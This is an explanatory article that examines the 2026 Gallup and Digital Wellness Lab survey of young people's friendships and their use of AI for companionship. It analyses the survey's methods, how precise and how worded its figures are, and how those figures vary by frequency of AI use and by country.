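# Who relies on AI for companionship in the November 2026 Gallup Gen Z friendship report

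## What is the report, and whom did it survey?

AI companionship is the use of an AI system for company or friendship. Some people use companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, which centre on conversation with an AI character. Others turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Much of what researchers know about how common AI companionship is comes from surveys, which differ a good deal in whom they reach.

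On 17 November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, published a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It mainly covered friendship, both face to face and online, and its relationship to wellbeing. FingerLakes1.com's *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that a median of 93% across the countries had a close friend they met in person, and a median of 37% had a close friend they knew only through the internet. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% of respondents had used AI for companionship, the figure that drew most attention.

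The lab's web address for the report contains the words "friendship in an online offline world". Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), an article in a Russian online newspaper, gives the title in Russian, which translates roughly as "Friendship in an online and offline world", with a subtitle about digital life, connections and the wellbeing of young people.

AI companionship takes up only part of the report. The researchers also asked about three kinds of human friends: those the respondent meets in person, those the respondent first knew offline and now mostly talks to online, and those the respondent knows only online. The shares for in-person and online-only friends add up to more than 100% because many respondents had both. Only 4% had a close digital friendship and no friend they saw in person, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a second article in the same newspaper.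 Of respondents with an in-person friend, 41% gave the friendship the top rating for closeness and support, compared with 26% of those with an online-only friend. Of respondents with close online friends, 68% wanted more time with friends in real life.

Household finances, safety at home and relationships with caregivers were more strongly associated with wellbeing than friendship or internet use was. Respondents who described their household's finances as comfortable, always felt safe at home and had a good relationship with a parent or other main caregiver rated their lives an average of 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who reported the opposite on all three counts, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. No online habit in the survey was associated with nearly as large a difference. These findings are useful context for any headline about lonely teenagers and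 chatbots that cites the study's 33% figure.

### Authors and funder

Gallup has polled the public for more than 90 years and runs both commissioned surveys and its own. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Five Years of Following the Science* dates the lab's launch to March 2021 and describes its work as "rigorous, independent research" that combines academic method with clinical insight. Gault wrote that Gallup partnered with the lab. Antipov (2026) wrote in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, a report on a Russian technology site, that the two presented the results together. Neither journalist said who wrote the questions, who ran the interviews or who did the analysis.

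A third organisation paid for at least part of the work. FingerLakes1.com reported that the researchers had support from the Pinterest Impact Fund, the philanthropic arm of the image-sharing company Pinterest. Pinterest is also named in the full title of Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital*, the web page Gallup used to launch the report. Pinterest says the fund has put more than 40 million US dollars into young people's emotional wellbeing since 2021. It also says that Gen Z is its fastest-growing audience and calls this spending "core to both our mission and to our business".

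Pinterest's funding of the survey matters because the company makes its money from the kind of online activity the survey measured, and it had taken a public position on the subject before the results came out. On 2 September 2026, Hutchinson (2026), in *Pinterest promotes its role in teen well-being*, described offline engagement as central to the company's promotion that year. A day later, Pinterest's press release *The wellbeing edit* (2026) presented the site to teenagers and their parents as a place "for doing, not scrolling" and contrasted it with social media platforms that trap their users. The survey results came out ten weeks later. Scrolling through short videos was the only online activity associated with lower life ratings after the researchers allowed for other factors. Watching longer videos showed no such link.

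Nothing in the coverage suggests that Pinterest altered any numbers. When sponsors influence a study, they usually do so through the choice of questions and activity categories, or through which findings go at the top of the press release. Researchers commonly guard against this by releasing the data and publishing a statement that the funder had no say in the questions, the analysis or the decision to publish. The press accounts mention no such safeguard for this study. The concern is weaker for the AI figures than for the figures on scrolling. Pinterest competes with chatbots for young people's time, like every online service, but its September campaign was about scrolling, and the 33% figure doesn't obviously help or hurt that campaign.

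### The respondents

Interviews ran from 28 May to 21 August 2026. The survey had 15,925 respondents, according to FingerLakes1.com, Antipov and Век. Neto (2026), in the Portuguese account *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, rounded this to about 16,000, while Gault incorrectly reported "more than 16,000 young people". Gault also described the whole study as an online survey, but it was conducted online in most of the countries, not all of them.

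Press coverage names 11 of the 16 countries. Век lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan, Poland, Italy and Spain, and Gault's article adds Canada, Brazil and Australia. All of these except Brazil are high-income countries, where most young people have a phone and a fast connection. The survey cannot represent young people worldwide, and the researchers described their findings as associations across the countries they surveyed.

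The survey also can't represent all of Gen Z, although it is labelled a Gen Z survey. The World Happiness Report (2026) counts everyone born in or after 1997 as Gen Z, which in 2026 means people up to the age of 29. Gallup's separate survey of Gen Z in the United States covers ages 14 to 29. The friendship survey covered only ages 15 to 22, eight of those sixteen years, or people born between the middle of 2003 and the middle of 2011. Most of the older half of the generation has left school and university, and many live with a partner or have children. Their reasons for talking to a chatbot may be quite different, and a figure for 15-to-22-year-olds gives little idea of them. The survey also missed the youngest teenagers, some of whom the Digital Wellness Lab had reached earlier in the year. Its *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) drew on nearly 3,000 people aged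 13 to 17 in Brazil, France and the United States.

The timing may also have affected the answers. The survey asked how often people had used AI in the past month, and for many respondents in the northern hemisphere, part of the fieldwork fell in the summer holidays. A student with no homework has fewer reasons to use a chatbot but perhaps more free time to talk to one. These opposing effects can't be measured from a single round of interviews.

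The researchers used nonprobability online samples in 14 countries and interviewed people face to face in probability samples in two. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Interviewers might draw districts at random, then households within each district, then one young person within each household. Even someone who has never heard of Gallup and seldom goes online can be selected. In a nonprobability sample, that chance is unknown. Respondents most often come from a panel they joined by signing up with a company that pays its members small sums to answer questionnaires. No one can calculate the chance that a given 17-year-old in Lyon or Osaka would have joined such a panel, and for most 17-year-olds it is close to zero.

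In the questionnaire for an earlier survey about chatbots, dated May 2026, the Digital Wellness Lab (2026) told participants that there were attention checks throughout, and that anyone who failed them would not be paid and would be reported to the survey company. The checks are there because some panel members rush through surveys for the money. Participants could skip questions and could withdraw at any point before submitting their answers. The press accounts do not mention whether the friendship survey used the same checks.

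Those accounts also leave out three other details that affect how far a reader can rely on the results. One is which two countries had face-to-face interviews. People tend to admit less to an interviewer in the room than on a screen, and a teenager might not admit to talking to an AI for company. If one of the two countries shows unusually low AI companionship, the interview method could be part of the reason, but readers can't allow for that without knowing which countries they are.

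Another is weighting, which counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex. Suppose young women make up 60% of a country's sample but only 50% of its young people. The pollster then multiplies each woman's answer by 50/60, about 0.83, and each man's by 50/40, or 1.25. Weighting corrects imbalances only in traits that the pollster has measured and has census figures for, so it can't correct for a trait such as a liking for new technology, which no census records.

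The remaining gap concerns parental consent. Respondents aged 15 to 17 are minors in most of these countries, and survey researchers often need a parent's agreement before interviewing them. This requirement protects respondents, but it also limits the sample to teenagers whose parents agree, and those parents may differ from the ones who refuse. Teenagers who think a parent might see their answers also have a reason to leave some things out.

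### The median across countries

FingerLakes1.com and Век both describe the 93% as a median, the middle value when the percentages for the 16 countries are put in order. With 16 values, this is usually calculated as the point halfway between the eighth and ninth. Gault and Antipov don't say whether the 33% for AI companionship is a median, but it probably is, since the report's other headline figures are.

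A median of this kind counts every country equally, so Australia counts as much as the United States, which has more than ten times as many people. A median of 33% across 16 countries can therefore differ widely from the share of all young people in those countries. For example, if 20%, 33% and 40% of young people in three imaginary countries use AI for company, the median is 33%. But if 40 million young people live in the first country and 5 million in each of the other two, the share of all young people is only about 23%.

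One country with an extreme result affects the median less than it would an average. Even if face-to-face interviewing had moved both countries that used it from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the median would have shifted by only two places in the order. The mix of survey methods is therefore a small concern for the 33% median, but a larger one for comparisons between individual countries.

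### How precise is the 33%?

Any sample gives a slightly different answer from the one that the whole population would give, simply because of who happened to be in it. For a random sample there is a formula for the likely size of that difference. If the 15,925 respondents were spread evenly, each country would have about 995. With a share of 33%, or 0.33, the formula runs:

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 995) ≈ 0.029

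The square root is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of plus or minus 2.9 points, which would cover the true value in 95 samples out of 100. A country's result of 33% would therefore be compatible with a true value from about 30% to 36%.

The margin of error is larger for differences between countries and for smaller groups. If two countries each have 995 respondents and shares near 33%, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance. Some of the report's figures cover only people who use AI for companionship, who would number around 330 in a typical country. A percentage near 50 in a group that size has a margin of more than 5 points. The formula gives a margin of 0.7 points for all 15,925 respondents together, but that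 applies to a pooled share, not to a median of 16 countries' shares.

Weighting widens these margins, because a sample in which some people count more than others contains less information than its size suggests. For example, in a survey from the same spring, *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) questioned 1,000 American adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, recruited from online panels. They reported a margin of 3.68 points after adjusting for weights. Without that adjustment, the margin would have been 3.1 points at a 50% share, where it is largest. Weighting therefore made the margin about a fifth wider, equivalent to interviewing about 710 people at random. If the Gallup survey's weights were equally uneven, its margin of 2.9 points would rise to about 3.5.

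This arithmetic assumes random selection, but 14 of the 16 national samples were not random. Pollsters often print a margin of error for panel surveys anyway, as Rainie and Husser did. That margin covers only chance error, and it holds only if weighting has removed every relevant difference between panel members and everyone else. That is hard to believe for a question about AI, because people who join online panels are by definition online, at ease with websites and willing to spend spare time on a screen for small rewards. They very likely use AI more than their neighbours of the same age and sex.

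Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of daily AI users turn to AI for company and a quarter of everyone else does. If daily users are 30% of a country's young people, the true share is 32.5%. A panel in which daily users are 40% would produce 35%. That 2.5-point error is nearly as large as the margin of sampling error, and a larger sample from the same panel would not reduce it.

Careless answers also inflate the figure, though by less. If 5% of a panel clicked yes or no at random, a true share of 30% would come out as 31%. The same 5% would more than double a true share of 2%, so careless answers mostly distort estimates of rare behaviours and have little effect on one that a third of respondents report. Other influences, mainly embarrassment, lower the figure. On balance, 33% is more likely to be somewhat too high than too low for young people in these countries, though probably by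 a few points and not by half. How broadly the question was worded is a separate issue, and perhaps a bigger one.

Век reports that the researchers will next study young people's experiences in more detail, with results due in early 2027.

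## What did the survey ask about AI companionship?

The researchers asked young people what they had used AI for, and companionship was one of the uses. According to Gault, 82% of respondents had looked up information with AI, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Journalists paraphrase the question without quoting its wording or giving the answer options, and a small change in either can move a result by several points.

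The three percentages add up to 183, so respondents could choose more than one use. They may have ticked items on a list or answered yes or no to each item. The yes-or-no format usually produces higher figures, because people working down a list tend to tick only the obvious items.

The researchers may instead have asked how often respondents did each thing, as the Digital Wellness Lab did in *Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025), an earlier survey of Americans aged 13 to 17. Its questionnaire offers five answers on how often teenagers use YouTube for school subjects or homework: never, rarely, sometimes, often and always. The friendship survey seems to have used a similar scale for some online habits, since Век reports that 72% watched short videos often or very often. On such a scale, 33% could mean everyone who gave any answer except "never", or only those who answered near the top, which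 would be a much stronger finding. But journalists use "often" when reporting the scrolling figures and not the AI figures, so the 33% most likely counts everyone who had used AI for company at all.

It is also unclear what time period the companionship question covered. Gault quotes the researchers on how much young people used AI "in the past month", but that phrase refers to AI use in general, and none of the accounts gives a period for companionship. The White Hatter's *What Teens Want From Their Friendships, Online and Offline* (2026), an article from a Canadian organisation that runs programmes for schools and parents, reports that one in four respondents in Canada "had used AI as a companion", without giving dates. If the question set no limit, someone who had a single such conversation two years ago could have answered yes. If it covered only the past month, a third would be a far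 more striking result, because it would exclude people who had tried AI companionship earlier and stopped.

### What respondents may have understood by companionship

The press accounts don't mention any definition of companionship given to respondents. In its 2025 questionnaire, the Digital Wellness Lab defined only some of its terms. Teenagers said how far they agreed that generative AI assistants "can act as a friend", and a note explained that "assistants" meant chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the lab did not define "friend". It also asked how often teenagers felt that they lacked companionship, an item from a standard loneliness scale, without defining companionship.

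Those AI questions also measured people's opinions, which may not match their own use. A teenager who had never opened a chatbot could agree that one can act as a friend. The friendship survey asked about respondents' own use, which is a better guide to behaviour, but the answers still depend on what each person counts as companionship. One 16-year-old might count any friendly chat with ChatGPT, while another might count only long conversations with a named character on Replika.

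Some young people may also avoid the word "companion". Spark and Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a research team that tested questions on young people and found that many attached a stigma to "AI companion" because they rejected the idea of a synthetic relationship. The term "AI character" worked much better. A respondent who felt that stigma might answer no despite spending many evenings talking to a chatbot. The effect is probably weaker if Gallup asked about using AI for companionship, because a person can admit to that activity without admitting to a relationship.

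Translation is another difficulty in a survey of 16 countries. Antipov's Russian article describes the 33% in one place as the share who used AI for friendly conversation, and in another as the share who use it as a conversation partner and companion. Friendly conversation is broader than companionship, so more people would say yes to it. Questionnaire translators face the same choice of words, and if they chose differently in different countries, some of the gap between those countries comes from the wording.

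### Where advice ends and company begins

Information and advice unsurprisingly rank well ahead of companionship. Companies build chatbots mainly for such tasks, and few people feel awkward about admitting to these uses. Advice and companionship are harder to separate, however.

Many requests for advice have nothing to do with companionship, such as questions about how to revise for an exam, fix a bicycle or choose a phone. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance was the most common use, at 28.8%, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. If young people's habits are similar, most of the 68% who asked for advice asked practical questions at least some of the time.

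A 17-year-old who has fallen out with a close friend might ask a chatbot at midnight what to do. The chatbot suggests an apology, she explains why that would be hard, it replies sympathetically, and they go on for an hour. She got advice, but she also had someone to talk to, or something close to it, when she didn't want to be alone with the problem. She could truthfully tick advice, companionship or both. Her choice would probably depend on how she remembered the conversation and whether she minded calling it companionship.

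Rainie and Husser handled such cases differently in their poll of American adults. They list asking for advice on personal matters like relationships among the things AI companion users do, along with seeking companionship when lonely. By that standard, the 17-year-old is a companion user whichever answer she chooses, though the Gallup figures may count her only among the 68%.

The published percentages don't show how many people used AI for both advice (68%) and companionship (33%). If both figures describe the same group, at least 1% must have done both, because the figures add up to 101%, and at most 33% did. The 33% could therefore miss many people who get emotional support from chatbots and call it advice. It could also include people who mainly wanted an answer and found the conversation pleasant. A follow-up question about the kind of advice would have separated personal problems from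 practical ones, but the press accounts don't mention one.

### Using, having and relying

Journalists have drawn different claims from the same answer. The White Hatter's is the most modest, that young Canadians had used AI as a companion, which would be true even if they had done so only once. Antipov opens in the present tense, writing that every third young person already uses AI this way, which suggests a habit. In the opening paragraph of Gault's article, 33% "said they had an AI companion", which suggests a lasting bond with a particular chatbot, but Gault later reverts to "used it as a companion". The strongest claim is in Antipov's headline, a question about what is wrong with a generation that has chosen a language model to talk to. This comes close to a claim of reliance, and it covers all young people rather than a third of them.

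An invented respondent shows how much these claims differ. Zofia is 19 and sees her friends several times a week. One night last winter, she was stuck at a railway station for two hours while her friends were asleep, so she chatted with ChatGPT about films until the train came. She enjoyed it but hasn't done it since. If an interviewer asked whether she had ever used AI for companionship, she could truthfully say yes and would be counted in the 33%. But she doesn't do it often, she wouldn't say that she has an AI companion, and her social life would stay the same without chatbots.

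The 33% figure doesn't show how many respondents are like Zofia, but the ChatGPT analysis that Zhao and colleagues cite suggests that there could be many. The analysis classed only 1.9% of messages as personal, which is compatible with the survey's 33% because the survey counted people rather than messages. If 100 users each sent 100 messages, and 33 of them sent six personal messages apiece while the rest sent none, personal messages would make up 198 of the 10,000, or about 2%. A third of people could therefore turn to a chatbot in this way while using it almost entirely for other things. The comparison is loose, since the analysis covers only ChatGPT and personal reflection is not quite the same as company.

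Whether someone has an AI companion depends partly on how they see it. Someone who talks to the same Replika character every day and has given it a name would probably say they have one. Someone who spends just as long talking to Gemini might find the idea absurd. Both would be counted as users in a question about AI use, but only the first would be counted in a question about having a companion.

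To say that someone relies on a chatbot for company is a stronger claim still, because it means they couldn't easily replace the company it gives them. To measure that, researchers would need to ask how often people turn to AI when they want company, whether they have anyone else to turn to, and how they manage when they can't use it. Pollsters can ask about dependence directly. In a survey of American adults reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 39% of people who used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers. That finding is about thinking for oneself and has little to do with friendship, but it shows how different a question about reliance has to be.

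The researchers use milder language than some of the coverage. Gallup describes the topic as "emerging AI companionship" on the report's launch page. In the passages on AI that Gault quotes, the researchers refer to "AI companionship" and "an AI companion", never to reliance. A one-sentence summary of the study on Gallup's *Wellbeing* page mentions in-person friendships and safe homes but not AI. The answers support only the claim that about a third of respondents had used AI for company, by their own understanding of the word and possibly only once.

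### A third of whom?

The meaning of the 33% also depends on which group it is a share of. It is probably a share of everyone surveyed, since Gault and The White Hatter refer to respondents and Antipov to participants. But journalists often leave out a phrase such as "among those who have used AI", and researchers have a reason to limit the question to that group, because it makes little sense to ask people what they use AI for if they have just said they never use it.

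The lab's 2025 questionnaire did this with YouTube. Teenagers who said they never watched it were asked whether they had used it at all in the past year, and those who answered no skipped the remaining YouTube questions. Percentages from those questions describe only YouTube users, unless the analysts count the teenagers who skipped them as answering no.

If the friendship survey treated AI in the same way, the headline figure would be too high as a description of all young people. Suppose that 90% of respondents had used AI and that 33% of those had used it for companionship:

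0.33 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30

If 33% is the share among AI users and 90% of respondents had used AI, then about 30% of all respondents had used it for companionship. If only 75% had ever used AI, the figure would fall to about 25%. If 33% is instead the share of all respondents and 90% had used AI, the share among AI users is 0.33 ÷ 0.90, or about 37%. In that case, a journalist could correctly report the same answers as 33% of all respondents or 37% of AI users.

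The base also affects comparisons between countries. Two countries could both have a figure of 33% among AI users, but if 95% of young people had used AI in one and 75% in the other, the figures among all young people would be about 31% and 25%.

The percentages are more likely shares of all respondents than of AI users, judging by the journalists' wording and the 82% who looked up information. If that 82% is a share of all respondents, at least 82% of them had used AI, which is easy to believe of this age group in 2026. If it is a share of AI users, 18% of them had never looked anything up with it. That is possible, since some may use AI only to write essays or make pictures, but it seems high for a tool that so many people treat as a search engine.

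### How the researchers measured frequency of use

The researchers did ask how often young people used AI in general. Gault reports that 20% of those in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used it "once a day or more". Nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month, including those who had not used it at all. The remaining third or so used it more than a few times a month but less than daily, so there was at least one answer option between "a few times" and "once a day", although the coverage doesn't give the full list.

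A category such as "once a day or more" covers a wide range of behaviour. It would include three of the nine steps on the lab's 2025 scale for YouTube and video games: about once a day, a few times a day and almost constantly. Someone who asks a chatbot about the weather each morning and someone who talks to one for four hours every evening are both daily AI users. Respondents also had to decide what counts as using AI. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results, and a person who reads several a day may not consider that using AI.

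The frequency answers also cover AI use of every kind, so they don't show how often anyone used AI for companionship. A student who does homework with ChatGPT every day, and who once talked to it because she was bored and alone, counts as a daily AI user who has used AI for companionship, even though she did so only once. Any comparison between daily AI users and everyone else therefore groups people by how often they use AI for any purpose.

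## Which young people use AI for companionship most?

Half of daily AI users had used AI for companionship, the highest share among groups with published figures, compared with a third of all respondents. The report also gives 42% for a second group, probably young people with an online-only friend. Gault and Antipov both write that these respondents were more likely than others to use AI for companionship, but neither gives a percentage, so the match is unconfirmed. Век reports a separate 42% from the same study, which is unrelated to AI companionship and refers to the share of people very attached to their devices who felt markedly lonely.

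### Daily AI users and everyone else

The 33% for all respondents already includes the daily users, so the figure for everyone else must be below 33%. How far below depends on how many respondents use AI daily:

rest = (overall − share × group rate) ÷ (1 − share)

In this formula, the overall figure is 33%, the group rate is the 50% among daily users, and the share is the proportion of respondents who use AI daily. If that share were 30%, then of every 100 respondents, 30 would be daily users, and 15 of those would have used AI for company. The other 18 of the 33 who have done so would come from the remaining 70 respondents, a rate of about 26%.

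The press accounts give the daily share only for some countries. In Gault's article it runs from 20% in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, where young people showed the least interest in AI, to almost 40% in Brazil. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a report on a separate survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, has a similar daily share of 22%. The median for the 16 countries probably lies somewhere between 20% and 40%, and the formula then gives these results:

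| Daily AI users, as a share of all respondents | AI companionship among everyone else | Daily AI users, as a share of those who used AI for companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 30% |
| 30% | 26% | 45% |
| 40% | 22% | 61% |

Daily users were therefore roughly twice as likely as everyone else to have used AI for company. But they would make up most of the people who did so only if more than a third of all respondents used AI daily. If 30% did, for example, more than half of the young people who had used AI for company would not be daily users.

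These results are approximate because the formula is exact only for a single population, and the 33% is probably a median across countries, as the 50% may be. For example, daily users might make up 20%, 30% and 40% of young people in three imaginary countries. If 60%, 50% and 40% of those daily users turn to AI for company, as do 20%, 30% and 28% of everyone else, the median daily share is 30%, the median rate among daily users is 50%, and the median for all young people is about 33%, much as in the survey. The formula gives about 25% for everyone else, but the actual median in this example is 28%. An error of that size would still leave a wide gap between daily users and the rest.

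The estimated 24-point gap between daily users and everyone else is unlikely to be due to chance. In a typical national sample of about 995 people, the 30% who are daily users would number roughly 300, and the margin of error for the gap would be about 6.5 points.

### Why part of the gap is built in

Part of the 24-point gap would exist even if daily users had no special interest in AI companionship, most obviously because the less-than-daily group includes people who never use AI. In *The AI Paradox*, 19% of young Americans said they never used it. Suppose the friendship survey had the same proportions, with 22% daily users and 19% who never use AI, and that the 33% is a share of all respondents. Then about 28% of everyone below daily use would have used AI for companionship. Excluding people who never use AI raises that figure to about 37% and shrinks the gap from 22 points to 13. The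 real reduction could be larger or smaller, because the American survey covers an older age range and only one country.

Frequent users also have more occasions for every kind of use. Someone who talks to a chatbot once a day has 365 conversations in a year, and someone who does so three times a week has 156. Imagine that both seek company in one conversation out of every 500. Their chances of having done so at least once during the year are:

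once a day: 1 − (499/500)^365 ≈ 52%

three times a week: 1 − (499/500)^156 ≈ 27%

Those results are very close to the survey's 50% and the 26% in the table, even though both people are equally keen on AI company. When people are asked whether they have ever done something, those with the most opportunities to do it tend to be the ones who say yes.

Opportunity can't be the whole explanation, though. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon University group behind Rainie and Husser's poll of American adults, classed 66% of daily chatbot users as companion users, compared with 49% of those who used chatbots a few times a week and 35% of those who used them a few times a month. Rainie and Husser found that even among people who used them only a few times a year, the share was 30%. Their definition includes amusement and role-play, so these levels aren't comparable with Gallup's,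 but the increase with frequency of use is still informative.

Daily users were only about twice as likely to be companion users as people who open a chatbot a few times a year, though they have perhaps a hundred times as many conversations. If everyone sought company in the same small fraction of conversations, and 66% of daily users were companion users, only about 1% of the occasional users would be. People evidently differ a good deal in what they want from a chatbot. Some seldom open one but use it for personal or social reasons when they do, while a third of daily users never use it that way.

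Cause and effect can also run in the other direction, because seeking company from AI makes people use it more often. A 16-year-old who talks to a Replika character every evening is a daily AI user for that reason alone. A small number of such people could account for much of the gap. Suppose again that 30 of every 100 respondents use AI daily and that 15 of those have used it for company. Suppose also that five of the 15 would use AI only now and then if they didn't use it for company. If the researchers classed those five by their other uses of AI, there would be 25 daily users, 10 of whom (40%) had used it for company. The figure for everyone else would rise to 23 out of 75, or about 31%, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 9.

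To separate these explanations, researchers could group people by how often they use AI for schoolwork, information and other practical tasks, so that evenings with a Replika character wouldn't make anyone a frequent user. If frequent practical users still had higher rates of AI companionship, researchers could then ask what portion of each person's conversations were for company. A similar portion in both groups would suggest that frequent users have more opportunity to use AI for company, while a larger portion among frequent users would suggest a stronger wish for it. To find out whether frequent use or companionship came first, researchers would have to question the same people several times over a year or so. The friendship survey questioned its respondents only once.

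### Young people with online-only friends

Although 37% of respondents had an online-only friend, just 4% had only digital friends, so at most about one in nine of those with an online-only friend had no in-person friends.

If the 42% does belong to this group, the same formula gives about 28% for respondents without an online-only friend:

(0.33 − 0.37 × 0.42) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.28

The gap is then 14 points, smaller than the 24-point gap for daily use but more than twice the margin of error in a typical national sample. Young people with an online-only friend would make up nearly half of those who had used AI for company. Many of them presumably also use AI daily, so adding the two groups' shares would count some people twice.

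Having an online-only friend may go with AI companionship because people turn to both when they don't get enough company where they live. For example, a 17-year-old in Warsaw might talk to a chatbot because her closest friend lives in Vancouver, is asleep for most of her day and can't meet her after school. This would explain why 68% of those with close online friends wanted more time with friends in real life. But the press accounts give no comparable figure for those without close online friends, who may want more time with their friends just as much.

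AI companionship could also supplement the human company people already have. A sociable 19-year-old might have friends at college, another group she plays games with online, and a chatbot she talks to on the bus. She would use AI for company because she likes conversation, and she would see her friends as often as before. This reading fits the large overlap between kinds of friendship. Gault reports the researchers' finding that digital friendships complemented in-person ones and did not replace them.

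The researchers didn't extend that conclusion to AI. In the passage Gault quotes, they write that the patterns "do not establish whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships". Antipov also reports that they could not determine why people with online friends turned to AI more often. Their caution is reasonable, because the association is compatible with both explanations and with others. Young people who make friends online probably spend more time there and are used to typing to people they have never met. That habit alone could lead them to both online friends and chatbots, whether or not they lacked company.

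In the survey, 93% of respondents had a close in-person friend, and 33% had used AI for company. Even if all of the roughly 7% without such a friend had used AI this way, they would make up only 7 of every 33 users. At least 26 of every 33, or nearly 80%, therefore had a close in-person friend. These figures are medians, so the result is approximate, but the margin is wide enough to rule out the simplest version of the substitute reading, in which young people mostly turn to AI because they have no close friends.

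Substitution could take a milder form that this calculation can't detect. A young man with three good friends may open ChatGPT at midnight when he would once have called one of them. The chatbot would have replaced a conversation, but he would have as many friends as before. The survey measured how many friends people had and how close they were, neither of which would reveal this change.

Researchers could learn more by comparing respondents who have only digital friends with those who have both digital and in-person friends. Higher AI companionship in the first group would favour the view that it substitutes for friends, while similar rates would favour the view that it supplements them. The first group is 4% of respondents, or about 40 people in a typical country, which is too few for a reliable percentage, but the roughly 640 across all 16 countries would be enough. The coverage doesn't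 include this comparison or a rate of AI companionship for respondents with no close friends of any kind. A firmer answer would require following people over time to see whether those who take up AI companionship then spend less time with friends.

### Age, gender, income and place of residence

The press accounts don't break down AI companionship by age, gender, household income or urban and rural residence. The researchers could have calculated most of these differences, because they used gender, age and how urban an area was in their analysis of respondents without friends, and they asked how comfortable each household's finances were. A breakdown by age would be especially useful because the survey grouped 15-year-olds who live with their parents with 22-year-olds who may have jobs and homes of their own.

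In the Digital Wellness Lab's 2026 survey of 13-to-17-year-olds, 46% of boys in the United States saw chatbots as a potential friend, compared with 33% of girls. The question was about opinion, not use, but the result gives some reason to expect that young men are more likely than young women to use AI for companionship, at least in the United States.

In Rainie and Husser's poll of adults, between 14% and 38% of each gender, racial and educational group used AI for companionship, compared with 66% of daily AI users. Among young people, demographic differences may likewise be smaller than the difference between daily users and everyone else. They would also be easier to interpret, because talking to a chatbot for company can make someone a daily AI user but doesn't affect their age or gender.

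Nothing in the coverage indicates that the researchers adjusted any difference in AI companionship for age, gender or country. Such an adjustment estimates how much of a gap would remain between people who are alike in those respects. The researchers did adjust another finding, quoted by Gault, that respondents with no close friends of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. That association remained substantial after they accounted for country, gender, age, how urban the area was and the quality of the relationship with parents or caregivers. But it concerns who has friends, so it doesn't support the 50% or the 42%.

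Gender alone probably couldn't explain the gap between daily users and everyone else. Suppose that 40% of young men and 20% of young women use AI daily, and that 43% of the men and 23% of the women have used it for company, regardless of how often they use it. Those gender differences are larger than the 13 points in the lab's survey, but they would only produce a gap of less than 5 points, with about 36% of daily users and 32% of everyone else having used AI for company. Age differences in both daily use and use for company would have to be even larger to account for most of the 24-point gap.

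If the researchers pooled all their respondents, the gap could partly reflect where people live. Young people from countries where daily use is common would make up more of the daily group, and AI companionship might also be more common in those countries. Calculating the rate among daily users within each country and taking the median would remove most of this problem.

The most useful adjustment for young people with online-only friends would be for how often they use AI. Suppose 40% of them use it daily, compared with 24% of other respondents, and having an online-only friend makes no further difference. With rates of 50% among daily users and 26% among everyone else, about 36% of those with an online-only friend would have used AI for company, compared with 32% of those without. Daily use would then explain about 4 points of the estimated 14-point gap, leaving about 10 unexplained.

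## How do countries differ, and how do users rate AI companionship?

The press accounts include a figure for AI companionship in only one country, Canada. According to The White Hatter, one in four young Canadians had used AI as a companion, compared with 33% overall. Journalists don't say which countries had the highest and lowest shares, but they do give daily AI use for six countries and quality ratings for two others, mainly in Gault's article. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the coverage.

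| Country | Use AI daily | Have used AI for companionship | Users who rated it highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | almost 40% | – | – |
| Italy and Japan | around 35% | – | – |
| United States and United Kingdom | 20% | – | – |
| Canada | 20% | about 25% | – |
| Australia | – | – | almost half |
| Poland | – | – | 12% |

### Daily use and companionship

Young Brazilians were about twice as likely to use AI daily as young people in the three countries at 20%. With samples of about 995, the margin of error for that gap is roughly 4 points, so chance can't explain a difference of nearly 20 points. The gap between Brazil and Italy or Japan is about 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

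Panel recruitment might inflate a figure like Brazil's, because panel members in a middle-income country are likely to be better educated and better connected than most people their age. This wouldn't apply if Brazil was one of the two countries with face-to-face interviews, which is possible because pollsters tend to use them where fewer people are online.

It would be natural to expect more AI companionship in countries with more daily use. Canada fits, with low figures for both, but one country can't establish a pattern. The rates estimated earlier, 50% among daily users and about 26% among everyone else, give an idea of how strong the pattern would be if those rates were the same everywhere:

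20% daily users: 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.26 ≈ 31%

40% daily users: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.26 ≈ 36%

Doubling daily use would therefore raise AI companionship by only about 5 points. Canada's 25% is about 6 points below the 31% this calculation predicts, and its margin of error is a little under 3 points, so something other than the number of daily users probably lowers Canada's figure.

One likely reason is that young people who don't use AI daily use it more often in some countries than in others. In Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, many seldom or never use AI, so they have few occasions to turn to it for company. In Brazil, many of those who don't use it daily may still open a chatbot several times a week.

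Figures for all 16 countries would help, but 16 is a small sample. A correlation measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). With 16 countries, it would have to reach about 0.5 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The pattern between countries could also differ from the pattern within them. Young people in Japan, for instance, might use AI every day for schoolwork but seldom for company. Japan would then have high daily use and low AI companionship, even if its daily users were more likely than other young Japanese to seek company from AI.

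### What a high rating means

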